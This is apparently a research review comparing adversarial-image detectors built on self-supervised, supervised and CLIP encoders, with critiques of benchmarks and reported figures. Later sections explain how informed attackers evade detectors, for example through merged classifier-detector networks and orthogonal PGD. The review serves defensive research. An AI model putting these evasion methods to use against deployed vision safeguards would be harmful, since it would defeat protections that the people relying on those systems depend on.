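On ImageNet-R, DINOv2 detected 82.8% of attacked images, while DTBA, the best supervised method, detected 62.3%. DTBA also flagged 15.8% of clean images, about twice DINOv2's 7.5%. A stricter threshold would reduce DTBA's false alarms but make it miss more attacks, so changing the threshold would not close the gap.

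But the comparison is also unequal because the supervised methods were trained only on the 50,000 ImageNet images, while DINOv2 was trained on a far larger and more varied collection. All three test sets probably differed less from DINOv2's training data than from that of the supervised methods.

### The same training data for every method

In a second experiment, Li, Angelov and Suri partly removed this inequality by fine-tuning the pretrained encoders on the same training data as the supervised methods. They then tested all the methods on both the training dataset and an unfamiliar one. ILSVRC is the ImageNet collection used in a long-running recognition competition. The cells again give the percentages for clean and attacked images.

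| Trained on, tested on | DINOv2 | MAE | DTBA | sim-DNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, same | 93.4 / 84.5 | 89.4 / 74.1 | 92.2 / 85.2 | 90.1 / 77.4 |
| ImageNet-R, CIFAR-10 | 92.4 / 81.7 | 89.0 / 73.4 | 85.3 / 76.9 | 81.5 / 70.6 |
| ILSVRC, same | 96.2 / 90.0 | 91.0 / 79.2 | 96.0 / 90.3 | 93.4 / 82.5 |
| ILSVRC, CIFAR-100 | 93.4 / 82.6 | 89.1 / 73.0 | 86.8 / 78.2 | 81.9 / 71.2 |
| CIFAR-100, same | 95.1 / 84.0 | 90.4 / 74.3 | 94.7 / 83.1 | 92.8 / 82.4 |
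| CIFAR-100, ImageNet-R | 90.5 / 79.4 | 85.4 / 70.5 | 88.2 / 69.9 | 83.6 / 65.9 |

When both detectors were trained and tested on ImageNet-R, DINOv2 recognised 84.5% of attacked images and DTBA 85.2%. They were also within a point of each other on the other two datasets. Training on ImageNet-R had raised DTBA's detection rate by 22.9 points and DINOv2's by 1.7, so nearly all of the 20-point gap in the first comparison came from testing DTBA on a dataset it had not been trained on.

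DINOv2 keeps a smaller lead over DTBA on unfamiliar data. When the detectors were trained on ImageNet-R and tested on CIFAR-10, DINOv2 recognised 81.7% of attacked images and DTBA recognised 76.9%. The lead was 4.4 points with ILSVRC and CIFAR-100, and 9.5 points in the last pairing. False alarms account for much of the difference. When testing moved from ImageNet-R to CIFAR-10, the share of clean images flagged rose from 7.8% to 14.7% for DTBA and from 6.6% to 7.6% for DINOv2.

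DINOv2's lead might have been even larger without fine-tuning. In the first comparison, before fine-tuning on ImageNet-R, it recognised 86.7% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, five points more than afterwards. Unicom, another pretrained encoder, fell from 84.1% to 80.4%. Training on one narrow dataset seems to have weakened these encoders' ability to handle others.

MAE does not share DINOv2's advantage. It caught fewer attacked images than DTBA in all three tests on familiar data and in two of the three on unfamiliar data. Its scores fell less than DTBA's from one dataset to the next, but they started much lower. Since MAE is also trained without labels, the lack of labels alone does not seem to explain DINOv2's performance.

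### What "supervised" covers

The four supervised entries are complete detection methods that differ in their features, decision rules and use of training data. We can't infer from the label "supervised" how their encoders were trained, and in some cases the label is misleading about the detector too.

Sim-DNN takes its features from VGG-16, an older image classifier. Soares and colleagues select representative images of each class as prototypes and flag an input if its similarity to the nearest prototype is too low. They stress that the method needs no training on attacks, so in this report's terms it combines a supervised encoder with a clean-only detector. The comparison lists SimCat as unsupervised, although it is trained on attacks.

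Sim-DNN's trouble with new datasets may also stem less from VGG-16 than from having prototypes only for the classes it was trained on. A clean photograph of an unfamiliar class can therefore look as suspicious as an attack. DINOv2 features with the same per-class prototypes might fail in the same way. Sim-DNN accepts features from any network, so replacing VGG-16 with DINOv2 would be a simple test.

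The TS detector, from *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (Kiani, Awan et al., 2021), depends on class labels at a different point. It feeds the predicted label and part of the image to a generative model, which redraws the rest. If an attack makes the classifier label a "go straight" traffic sign as "go straight or turn right", the redrawn sign mixes the two and no longer matches the original. The detector combines four measures of mismatch and abnormality, using one model trained on DeepFool and PGD images and another trained only on clean ones. The generator learns what each label looks like from its training classes, so new classes could undermine the method regardless of the encoder.

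DTBA is the strangest case, since every headline comparison above depends on it. *Detection Tolerant Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Automatic Modulation Classification With Deep Learning* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), the paper cited for it, describes an attack on networks that classify radio signals, not a detector for images. Readers therefore can't tell from the citation what the best supervised method was.

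The closest comparison of the two kinds of encoder at equal size is between SimCat, with 27.8 million parameters, and TLC, with 27.5 million. Chyou, Su and Hsu (2023) introduced TLC, a classifier trained on class labels, in *Unsupervised Adversarial Detection without Extra Model*. They changed its loss to keep the outputs for all the wrong classes at about the same value. An attack can then do little except lower the output for the right class, so the detector flags an image whose highest output is unusually low.

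In the first comparison, SimCat caught 1.2 points more attacked images than TLC on ImageNet-R and 4.9 more on CIFAR-10, but 1.4 fewer on COCO. It also passed slightly more clean images on all three. This gap is much smaller than the one between DINOv2 and DTBA, though the detection rules still differ. The TLC figures should also be treated with caution, because TLC raised false alarms on 15.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images here, against the 2.5% Chyou and colleagues reported. False alarms don't depend on the choice of attack, so the difference must come from the training data, the thresholds or the re-implementation.

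### Size

DINOv2 has 27 times as many parameters as TS and nearly twice as many as DTBA. A larger encoder could give better features whether or not it learned from labels. In this study, however, size was a poor predictor of performance. PAA-ResNet-S, with 27 million parameters, detected 83.1% of attacked images on ImageNet-R, compared with 82.8% for DINOv2, while sim-DNN did poorly with 664 million parameters.

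Larger encoders may sometimes perform worse. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compares DINOv2 encoders of 22, 86 and 304 million parameters in a system that detects defects in photographs of manufactured goods. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, the smallest worked best. The paper suggests that deeper networks turn small pixel changes into larger feature changes, which hurts this system but might help a trace detector. It would therefore be sensible to compare encoders of equal size, although nobody can say in advance which encoder a difference in size would favor.

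### Weak attacks and unaware attackers

Most of the attacks in Li, Angelov and Suri's tests used small perturbations. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the perturbation budget was 0.008 for FGSM (about 2/255), 0.01 for PGD (about 2.6/255) and 0.03 for BIM (just under the usual 8/255). The other four attacks were DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, JSMA (which changes a small number of pixels) and SSAH (which alters fine detail).

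The PGD settings also look odd. The listed step size is 0.02, twice the budget, so each step moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient to an edge of its permitted range. The attack can therefore only switch these values between the two extremes, which could make 40 steps of PGD much less effective than they sound.

Attacks with small perturbation budgets are harder to detect because they change the image less, but they also fail more often. Each score averages 10,000 images under seven attacks, which suggests that failed attacks were included, whereas Kiani and colleagues excluded them. If they were included, an image that still gets its correct label would count as a miss, even though it gives a disagreement detector nothing to find. Part of the difference between methods could then reflect how they treat harmless noise.

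None of the seven attacks takes the detector into account, so the results apply only to unaware attackers.

### Newer work with DINO and masked autoencoders

*DINOv3* (2025), the report on DINOv2's successor, gives some reason to expect stable features across datasets. A linear classifier trained on the seven-billion-parameter encoder's features for ordinary ImageNet photographs scored 88.4% on the standard validation images and 91.1% on ImageNet-R. The report also includes a test set called ImageNet-Adversarial, but this contains naturally difficult pictures without perturbations, so good scores there are not evidence of resistance to attacks. Classification accuracy also doesn't show whether attacked images would stand out.

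*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) uses a better experimental design for a related task, recognising AI-generated images. It freezes encoders from several families and fits the same kind of readout to each. Encoders trained to give matching features to different views of an image transferred most reliably to unfamiliar image generators, and DINOv3 was the strongest. The paper suggests that its detector also withstands blur, noise and compression because DINOv3 has learned to ignore such changes. Ignoring them could be a drawback when detecting adversarial examples by trace.

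Masked autoencoders allow a different kind of detector, based on reconstruction error. *MedFedPure* (2025), a defence for medical images, has the autoencoder reconstruct masked patches and treats a large error as a sign of attack. A supervised encoder could not directly replace the autoencoder because it has no decoder. A fair comparison would need a decoder trained on supervised features.

*MedFedPure* also deals with unfamiliar datasets by avoiding a fixed threshold. It ranks the images in each dataset by reconstruction error, flags a set percentage with the largest errors, and sends those to a second network for cleaning. The number of flagged images therefore doesn't increase when errors rise across the whole dataset, but it also doesn't change with the number of attacks. At a setting of 10%, the system flags 100 of 1,000 images even if all are clean, and if 300 are attacked it can catch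 at most a third of them.

Other recent detectors address unfamiliar attacks instead of unfamiliar datasets. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on PGD images and reports that it stays accurate on four other attacks, including AutoAttack. However, it splits each dataset into training and test images, and it uses image-text models. *FeatureLens* (2025) reports good transfer between attacks with a small classifier that uses only 51 numbers per image. If so few features are enough, successful transfer to new attacks is weak evidence for any particular way of training a large encoder.

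No study yet seems to have compared DINO or MAE features with those of a supervised encoder of equal size, using the same decision rule on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The frozen-encoder design used for AI-generated images would allow this comparison with little change. It would need attacked images instead of generated ones and a supervised network of the same size among the encoders.

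## Detectors built on image-text encoders

CLIP learns from captions instead of class labels, so it belongs to neither group in the comparison between supervised and self-supervised encoders. Two recent papers report high scores for detectors built on CLIP, but neither replaces CLIP with a similarly sized encoder that is supervised or trained on images alone. Their results therefore show that CLIP's features can reveal attacks, but not that training on captions is the reason.

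### Small trained parts on a frozen encoder

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, built a detector for attacked photographs of faces. The detector leaves CLIP's image encoder and text encoder frozen and adds two trained parts. One is an adapter, a two-layer network $A$ that adjusts the image features $f$:

$$f^*=\alpha\,A(f)+(1-\alpha)\,f .$$

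Here $\alpha$ sets how much of the adjustment enters the result. The other part is a pair of prompts that end in "Clean" and "Adversarial", with 4 to 24 trained vectors before these labels instead of ordinary words. The text encoder turns each prompt into a vector, and the detector chooses the prompt whose vector is more similar to the image's. The full version combines the scores of the adapter and the prompts, and trains 0.59 million parameters, about 0.15% of the whole model.

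Zhang and colleagues trained their detector on 1,999 clean faces and 8,000 attacked ones, 1,000 from each of eight attacks. It is an attack-trained detector because they used cross-entropy on images labeled clean or attacked, although they present the method as learning what clean images look like so that any attack stands out. "Universal" refers to how well the detector transfers to other attacks.

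The eight attacks are closely related. Seven are FGSM, BIM, PGD and four variants that add a random start (RFGSM), momentum (MIFGSM), random resizing (DIFGSM) or small shifts of the image (TIFGSM). The eighth, TIPIM, is an iterative attack designed to hide a person's identity from face recognition. The test includes no Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool or Square Attack images.

### Unseen attacks on faces

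After training on all eight attacks, the detector was 99.87% accurate on seven of them and 99.80% on TIPIM. Zhang and colleagues then trained it on one attack at a time. The table shows some of the results as percentage accuracy at a budget of 5/255.

| Trained on | FGSM | PGD | TIFGSM | TIPIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 94.5 |
| PGD | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 96.5 |
| TIFGSM | 98.5 | 98.3 | 99.8 | 99.1 |
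| TIPIM | 98.8 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 99.5 |

These accuracies overstate detection performance, because most of the test images seem to be attacked. The paper also reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for clean and attacked images. For training on FGSM and testing on TIPIM, macro-F1 is only 84.4%, while accuracy is 94.5%. Both numbers are consistent with a test set in which about 7% of the images are clean and nearly all the errors are missed attacks. On such a test set, labeling every image as attacked would give about 93% accuracy.

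On this reading, the detector still transfers well, missing only about 6% of TIPIM images. False alarms also seem rare. The fully trained detector has the same 99.87% accuracy on seven attacks, which suggests that its errors are mostly false alarms on a shared set of clean images. If all of its errors are false alarms, it flags just under 2% of clean images.

Raising the perturbation budget to 10/255 increases the accuracy of a detector trained on FGSM and tested on TIPIM to 99.7%, so larger perturbations are easier to detect in this setting.

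Zhang and colleagues say that the clean images come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and that they attacked images from CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality version. If the clean images did not go through the same processing as the attacked ones, the detector could have scored highly by recognising the processing rather than the attacks. The test also has no images with harmless noise, and the paper does not name the model that the attacks were meant to fool.

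The only outside baseline, a ResNet-18 with all 11.18 million parameters trained for detection, reached 97.92% accuracy, compared with 99.87% for the CLIP detector. The CLIP model is about 35 times as large, and the paper does not say whether the ResNet-18 was pretrained, so the gap could come from model size, pretraining of any kind, or training on captions.

### Ten sentences instead of attacked images

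Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, fit no parameters on attacked images. Their detector, A4D, compares an image with ten fixed sentences, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". It works in four steps:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the image into a vector, and the detector computes its cosine similarity $u_j$ to each sentence $j$.
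2. The detector subtracts the average similarity $m_j$ of 200 clean images from the target dataset and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma_j$.
3. It combines the ten results with weights $v_j$, the first principal component of the clean images' standardised similarities. This is the combination that varies most among clean images.
4. A high total indicates an attack:

$$s(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{10} v_j\,\frac{u_j(x)-m_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

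In an invented example with two sentences, clean images have an average similarity of 0.20 to the first, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 0.21 to the second, with a standard deviation of 0.02. An attacked image has similarities of 0.23 and 0.24, which are 3 and 1.5 standard deviations above average. If the two similarities are positively correlated, both weights are 0.71, and the weighted sum of these deviations gives a score of about 3.2. With a correlation of 0.2, clean scores have a standard deviation of 1.1, so the attacked image stands out at about 2.9 standard deviations above the clean average.

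The weights are an odd choice for a detector because, unlike Mahalanobis distance, they favour the direction in which clean images vary most. The method can still work because all ten sentences describe some kind of damage, so a combination with mostly positive weights acts as a general damage score. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary. Reversing every $v_j$ would fit the clean images equally well but turn an AUC of 98% into 2%, so the method requires an assumption about which direction indicates an attack.

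Once the image vector is scaled to length 1, every later step in A4D is linear, so its score has the form $w^\top\phi(x)+b$, like SimCat's. A4D builds $w$ from sentences, whereas SimCat finds it from attacked images.

### Results on four classifiers

Krakover and colleagues attacked four classifiers, using a budget of 8/255 for the five attacks that take one. Each cell below gives the AUC in per cent, first for A4D and then for a wavelet method that estimates pixel noise and uses no pretrained encoder.

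| Attack | Wide-ResNet | ResNet-34 | DeiT-Small | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.6 / 99.6 | 94.7 / 99.6 | 99.2 / 96.0 | 93.8 / 94.1 |
| PGD | 99.7 / 97.4 | 98.0 / 97.4 | 98.2 / 95.1 | 95.4 / 87.3 |
| AutoAttack | 99.8 / 97.7 | 96.8 / 97.6 | 98.4 / 93.7 | 97.9 / 87.7 |
| BIM | 99.4 / 82.9 | 96.3 / 82.5 | 97.8 / 90.4 | 83.2 / 69.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 78.0 / 50.5 | 86.3 / 50.5 | 77.3 / 50.9 | 62.8 / 50.4 |
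| DeepFool | 77.6 / 50.1 | 85.6 / 50.0 | 78.6 / 50.6 | 63.5 / 50.2 |
| Square Attack | 93.6 / 70.3 | 95.6 / 70.5 | 97.8 / 56.9 | 98.2 / 70.4 |

On FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, the wavelet method does nearly as well as CLIP against most of the classifiers, and sometimes better. High scores on these attacks are weak evidence for any encoder, since a simple noise measurement can also reach them. CLIP's features help more on BIM and Square Attack. On Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, the wavelet method is at chance and CLIP does better, but its AUC of 63% to 86% is still low. Krakover and colleagues found that the perturbations from these two attacks follow image edges more than those from the other attacks do, and suggest that CLIP responds mainly to changes that resemble random noise.

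The A4D paper also reports results for the Mahalanobis detector, which uses features from the attacked classifier. This is the closest the paper comes to comparing CLIP with supervised features. With tuning for each attack, the Mahalanobis detector's average AUC was 77.0% on the Wide-ResNet and 78.9% on the ResNet-34, well below A4D's 92.5% and 93.3%. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, Mahalanobis did better, with 88.9% to A4D's 85.0%. Without this tuning, it still reached 83.4% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, and 98.3% on BIM, where A4D had 83.2%. CLIP's lead therefore depends on which supervised network it is compared with. The two methods also use different scoring rules, and the Mahalanobis scores come from a competitor's re-implementation.

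### What "zero-shot" leaves out

A4D computes its score without attacked images, but Krakover and colleagues used attacked images to design it. They picked the sentences by hand based on their performance on a validation set. The wording matters a great deal. The obvious prompt "A noisy image" hardly separated clean from attacked images for any attack. They also chose principal components over three other ways of combining the similarities by comparing AUCs on the same seven attacks used in the main test.

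That comparison used Tiny-ImageNet and attacks on DeiT-Small. The winning rule's scores are identical to the DeiT-Small scores in the main results, so those main results are validation scores and probably somewhat optimistic. The choice of rule may matter little, since averaging percentile scores gave 91.0%, compared with 92.5% for the winning rule. The choice of sentences could matter more, but the paper does not report results for a random selection of plausible sentences.

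The claim that the method does not depend on the classifier has better support. A4D never uses the classifier's outputs, and it detected attacks on the Wide-ResNet and ResNet-34 about as well as attacks on DeiT-Small. The lower average on ConvNeXt-Tiny shows that the classifier still matters indirectly, because it shapes the perturbation.

### Do captions count as supervision?

Researchers have never agreed on whether learning from images paired with text counts as supervised or self-supervised. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021), which introduced CLIP, lists four earlier methods that learn this way. Their developers had described one as unsupervised, one as self-supervised, one as weakly supervised and one as supervised. Radford and colleagues call the captions supervision.

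The argument for calling CLIP self-supervised is based on its loss. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) treats a caption as another view of the image. On this account, CLIP and SimCLR differ mainly in where the positive example comes from. Also, most captions on the web were written for purposes other than training, so nobody has to sort the images into classes.

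Captions can carry the same information as labels, even when the training loss is called "self-supervised". Santurkar and colleagues wrote artificial captions for COCO that only named the labelled objects in each image. CLIP-style training on these captions gave features that averaged 59.2% accuracy on other classification datasets, slightly better than the 57.5% with captions written by people.

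Class names also influenced which images CLIP was trained on. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs by searching for 500,000 words and phrases, with at most 20,000 pairs for each. The list included the entries of WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet takes its class names. CLIP matched the accuracy of the original supervised ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any ImageNet training images.

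Whether CLIP counts as self-supervised depends on the question. A defender who wants to avoid labelling images can treat it as label-free. For someone asking whether human categories make an encoder discard the traces of an attack, CLIP is partly supervised. If captions count as supervision, the comparison between CLIP and the ResNet-18 is not evidence about self-supervised encoders. Otherwise, the two detectors are further examples of a label-free encoder working well, but they still lack the supervised control needed to show an advantage.

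Captions may also teach an encoder something that class labels and image-only training don't. Some captions describe the picture itself as blurred, grainy or black and white, and an encoder can learn to place such words near the matching images. This could be why A4D's sentences work. A4D would be hard to test with a supervised classifier or DINOv2, because neither has a text encoder to supply the ten directions. A substitute could be the average shift that random noise causes in clean images' features, which any encoder can provide without attacked images.

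### Data and scale

*Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original CLIP processed 12.8 billion image-text examples in training, counting repeats, while the original DINO processed 384 million images, about one thirty-third as many. Any difference between a detector built on CLIP and one built on an ImageNet encoder could come from this difference in the amount of training.

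Controlled experiments outside attack detection suggest that the gap matters. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong et al., 2025) trained image-only encoders and CLIP models on the same two billion web samples. Image-only encoders with at least five billion parameters beat CLIP on average when a language model used their features to answer questions about images. Researchers had often attributed CLIP's lead on such tasks to its training on captions.

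Liu and colleagues trained CLIP and DINO on the same ten million images, with the same architecture and number of epochs. Their ImageNet accuracy was similar, at 65.8% and 66.4% respectively, but CLIP's features were more sensitive to the type of object and DINO's to colour and style. Greater sensitivity to low-level appearance might help a detector that looks for traces of an attack, but they did not test any attacks.

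Santurkar and colleagues come closest to the design that detection research needs. They trained encoders on the same COCO images in three ways: with labels, with captions, and with SimCLR, which uses only the images. Fitting SimCat's linear detector to these encoders would compare the three kinds of training on nearly equal terms. Their results also show that small details can matter a lot, since using CLIP's usual image augmentations instead of SimCLR's lowered the caption-trained encoder's average accuracy on other datasets by 10%.

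A different argument for image-text encoders comes from the shape of their feature space. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, measured several of them and found that the features concentrate in fewer directions than those of a supervised ResNet-50. They argue that attacks push an image's features out of this narrow region and so further from a random clean image. If $z$ is a clean feature vector, $\mu$ the average one and $\delta$ the movement that an attack causes, the average squared distance to a random clean vector changes by

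$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2+2\,\mathbb{E}\,[\delta^\top(z-\mu)] .$$

If the movement is unrelated to the image's position, the second term is zero and the distance grows in any encoder, including a supervised one. Concentrated features could still help, because they leave more directions in which clean images hardly vary. But the comparison of feature spaces is between a ResNet trained on ImageNet and models that also differ in architecture and training data, so the difference in shape may not come from captions.

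### Attackers who target CLIP

Neither detector was tested against an attacker who knew how it worked. CLIP's weights are public and A4D's ten sentences are in the paper, so an attacker could compute the gradient of the detection score and use it to lower the score while fooling the classifier.

Results for another CLIP detector suggest that this would work at least partly. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* describes a detector trained on attacks that also uses an image's similarities to general sentences. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 98.9% on ordinary PGD and 99.6% on Carlini–Wagner. When the attacks also targeted the detector, its AUC fell to 82.4% and 78.6%.

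## Attackers who know the detector

Most of the detection scores so far come from attacks aimed only at the classifier. They are weak evidence of security, because an attacker who learns about the detector can also try to make its score look normal. The SimCat and BEYOND papers each test their own detector against such an attacker. Both detectors lost much of their power, and neither test included a supervised encoder for comparison.

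### Ten detectors, three attackers

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first is unaware of the detector, and the second has full knowledge of it. The third knows the detection method and how the developers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.

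Even against the unaware attacker, six of the ten did much worse than their developers had claimed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One of the ten uses the inner layers of a supervised CIFAR-10 classifier. It caught 99% of images from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. Another detector measures how densely training images surround an input in the classifier's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples lay in a denser region than their originals, so they scored as more normal.

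All ten failed against the fully informed attacker. For some of them, Carlini and Wagner merged classifier and detector into one network with an extra class for "attacked". Let $Z_i$ be the classifier's logit for class $i$ out of $N$, and let $D$ be the detector's output, which is positive when it raises an alarm. The merged network has logits

$$G_i=Z_i\ \ (i\le N),\qquad G_{N+1}=(D+1)\,\max_j Z_j .$$

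If the classifier's largest score $Z_j$ is 5 and the detector's output is $D=0.4$, the extra class scores 7 and wins. If $D=-0.2$, the extra class scores 4 and the classifier's answer stands. An ordinary attack that makes $G$ output a chosen wrong class has therefore evaded the detector too. Against the detector that reads inner layers, the average $L_2$ change the attack needed rose only from 0.169 to 0.227, still too small for people to see.

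A test with an informed attacker can easily make a detector look more robust than it is if the attack is weak. One detector based on dropout runs the network many times with random units switched off and raises an alarm if the predictions vary. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a merged network like the one above, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They traced the failure to their loss function, whose values were badly scaled for gradient descent. They then attacked a sample of the randomised networks together, averaging the loss over them, and succeeded 98% of the time.

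They still rated dropout as the best of the ten, because attacks on CIFAR-10 had to change the image about five times as much to succeed. BEYOND resembles it in that the attacker must also get the same wrong answer from many variations at once.

### Spending one budget on two aims

An informed attacker must fool the classifier and lower the detector's score within a single perturbation budget. The usual method minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that this often wastes budget. The attack may push the detector's score further below the alarm threshold than necessary while the classifier still gives the right answer. The right weight between the two losses can also change during an attack.

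Their selective variant never works on an aim that it has already met. At each step, it follows the classifier's gradient if the image does not yet have the target label, and the detector's gradient if it does. The orthogonal variant also removes the part of each step that would undo progress on the other aim. Let $a$ be the gradient of the classifier's loss for the target label and $b$ the gradient of the detector's score. While the label is still wrong for the attacker, the attack moves the image against

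$$a-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}\,b ,$$

and once the label is right, it swaps the roles of $a$ and $b$.

If an image has two pixels, the gradient of the classifier's loss might be $a=(2,1)$ and the gradient of the detector's score $b=(-1,1)$. A small step of $-\eta a$ lowers the loss by $5\eta$ but raises the detector's score by $\eta$. The formula replaces $a$ with $(1.5,\,1.5)$, and a step of $-\eta(1.5,\,1.5)$ lowers the loss by $4.5\eta$, a tenth less, while leaving the detector's score unchanged.

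Bryniarski and colleagues tried both variants on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The table shows how often the better variant in each case produced a randomly chosen wrong label without triggering the detector, as a percentage of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Detector | What it checks | Developers' figure | Budget 0.01 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Activations that match decoy patterns planted in training | 2 | 100 | 100 |
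| DLA | Activations in the classifier's dense layers | at most 13 | 83 | 100 |
| SID | Disagreement with a second classifier that has a wavelet layer | at most 9 | 93 | 100 |
| SPAM | Differences between neighbouring pixels | 3 | 99 | 100 |

DLA looks for traces of an attack in a network's activations, and SID looks for disagreement between two classifiers. Both used supervised networks, and orthogonal PGD evaded both. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying orthogonal PGD blindly to new detectors, because other defences may make an attacker waste perturbation budget in other ways. A detector that withstands orthogonal PGD has passed a demanding test, but a different attack may still break it.

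### SimCat

Moayeri and Feizi attacked their linear detector on ImageNet after fitting it on 25 examples of each of the eight attacks. They started from an image $\hat x$ that was already attacked and added a further change:

$$\delta=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le 2}\;L\big(f(\hat x+\delta),y\big)+L\big(d(\hat x+\delta),1\big).$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $y$ the true label and $d$ the detector, which should output 1 for an attacked image. The detector was also hardened over 20 rounds by adding images from this attack to its training set, along with altered copies of the clean images ("augmentation") to keep the set balanced.

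| Version of SimCat | Accuracy on ordinary test images (%) | Attacked images still caught under the adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.2 | 39.3 |
| With augmentation only | 74.9 | 37.4 |
| With adversarial training | 74.2 | 68.0 |
| With adversarial training and augmentation | 73.6 | 71.7 |

The caption to these results defines the last column as the share of images that evade the detector, but the paper's discussion makes sense only if the column shows the share that the detector catches.

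An $L_2$ budget of 2 is small for a 224-by-224 colour image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, each value moves by about 1.3/255. The original SimCat missed 61% of attacked images after a change much smaller than the usual limit of 8/255 per value. This fits the fragility of SimCLR features under direct attack, although a first attack had already changed each image by its full budget before the second began.

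The attack was probably not the strongest available. Most of the starting images already fool a classifier, and the score measures only whether they evade the detector. But the classifier's term in the formula still pushes the attack to make the wrong answer more confident, a waste that Bryniarski and colleagues describe. An attack on the detector's term alone might have lowered the 39% further.

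The recovery to 72% is harder to interpret. Adversarial training changed only the detector's 2,049 fitted parameters, not the encoder, so SimCLR features seem to contain directions that this attack cannot easily exploit. However, Moayeri and Feizi tested the hardened detector only on the type of attack they had trained it on, at a single budget. They also give no false-positive rate. With 73.6% accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the detector could be flagging up to 53% of the clean ones.

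Training a detector on attacks aimed at itself is an established idea. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes it as a game in which the attacker changes the image to raise the detector's loss and the defender changes the detector's parameters to lower it. A convincing test of such a detector would use stronger attacks than those in training, at several attack budgets.

### BEYOND's two checks

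He and colleagues claim that BEYOND resists informed attackers because its two checks pull an attack in opposite directions. The attacker has to make the self-supervised head give the wrong label to most of the 50 altered copies, and must also keep the features of those copies close to the features of the image itself. In their adaptive attack, the attacker minimises

$$L_c(x+\delta,t)+\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}L_s(\hat x_i,t)-\frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\big(r(x+\delta),\,r(\hat x_i)\big),$$

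where $t$ is the target label, $L_c$ the classifier's loss, $L_s$ the loss of the self-supervised head and $\hat x_i$ an altered copy of the attacked image. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much effort goes into keeping the features similar.

They argue that changing the copies' labels takes a large perturbation, while keeping the features similar takes a small one. Both heads sit on the same encoder, so the two gradients partly cancel. But this argument concerns how far a copy's features move from those of the clean image, whereas the detector compares the copy with the attacked image. An attack that moves the image and all its copies to the same wrong place passes both checks. In one dimension, let the clean image and its copies lie at 0, with the class boundary at 3. If the attack moves the image to 5 and the copies to 4.8, the labels are wrong but the features still match.

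The aims therefore conflict only while the budget is too small to move everything together. Consistent with this, He and colleagues found that the gradients conflicted less as the perturbation grew, and that the attack broke BEYOND completely at budgets above 16/255. The label check was more useful than the similarity check against small perturbations and less useful against large ones.

The next table gives BEYOND's AUC in per cent for different values of $\alpha$, at a budget that the paper does not state.

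| $\alpha$ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.0 | 63.9 | 64.6 | 76.2 | 88.6 | 92.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.6 | 88.5 | 91.6 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 94.4 |

At $\alpha=0$ the attacker ignores the similarity check, and BEYOND still has an AUC of 82% on CIFAR-10. He et al. take this as proof that the detector does not rely on attacks transferring badly to its encoder, which is fair, since this attacker targets the self-supervised labels directly. At $\alpha=1$ the attacker targets both checks and the AUC falls to 64%, not far above chance. If the two aims cancelled each other, adding the second would not help the attacker this much. On CIFAR-100 adding it hardly helps, and the paper does not explain the difference.

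At a budget of 8/255, BEYOND resisted the adaptive attack better with fewer copies, which He and colleagues attribute to the greater variety among a small set.

They also ran orthogonal PGD on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Attack variant and budget | Ordinary classifier with BEYOND | Adversarially trained classifier with BEYOND |
|---|---|---|
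| Orthogonal, 0.01 | 88.4 | 96.3 |
| Orthogonal, 8/255 | 13.8 | 94.5 |
| Selective, 0.01 | 79.6 | 95.8 |
| Selective, 8/255 | 8.0 | 91.5 |

The paper's main text gives 13.8% as the worst case, but the selective variant in the appendix lowers it to 8.0%. BEYOND does better than the four detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues broke, which all fall to 0% or 0.4% at 8/255. Its advantage is large at the small budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), but it fails on most images at the usual budget.

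### How much the hardened classifier contributes

Much of the 94.5% comes from the adversarially trained classifier, since the same detector keeps 14% with an ordinary one. The four adversarially trained classifiers that He and colleagues combined with BEYOND keep at least 62% accuracy under AutoAttack on their own. He and colleagues do not report how such a classifier performs alone under orthogonal PGD, so its exact contribution to the 94.5% is unknown.

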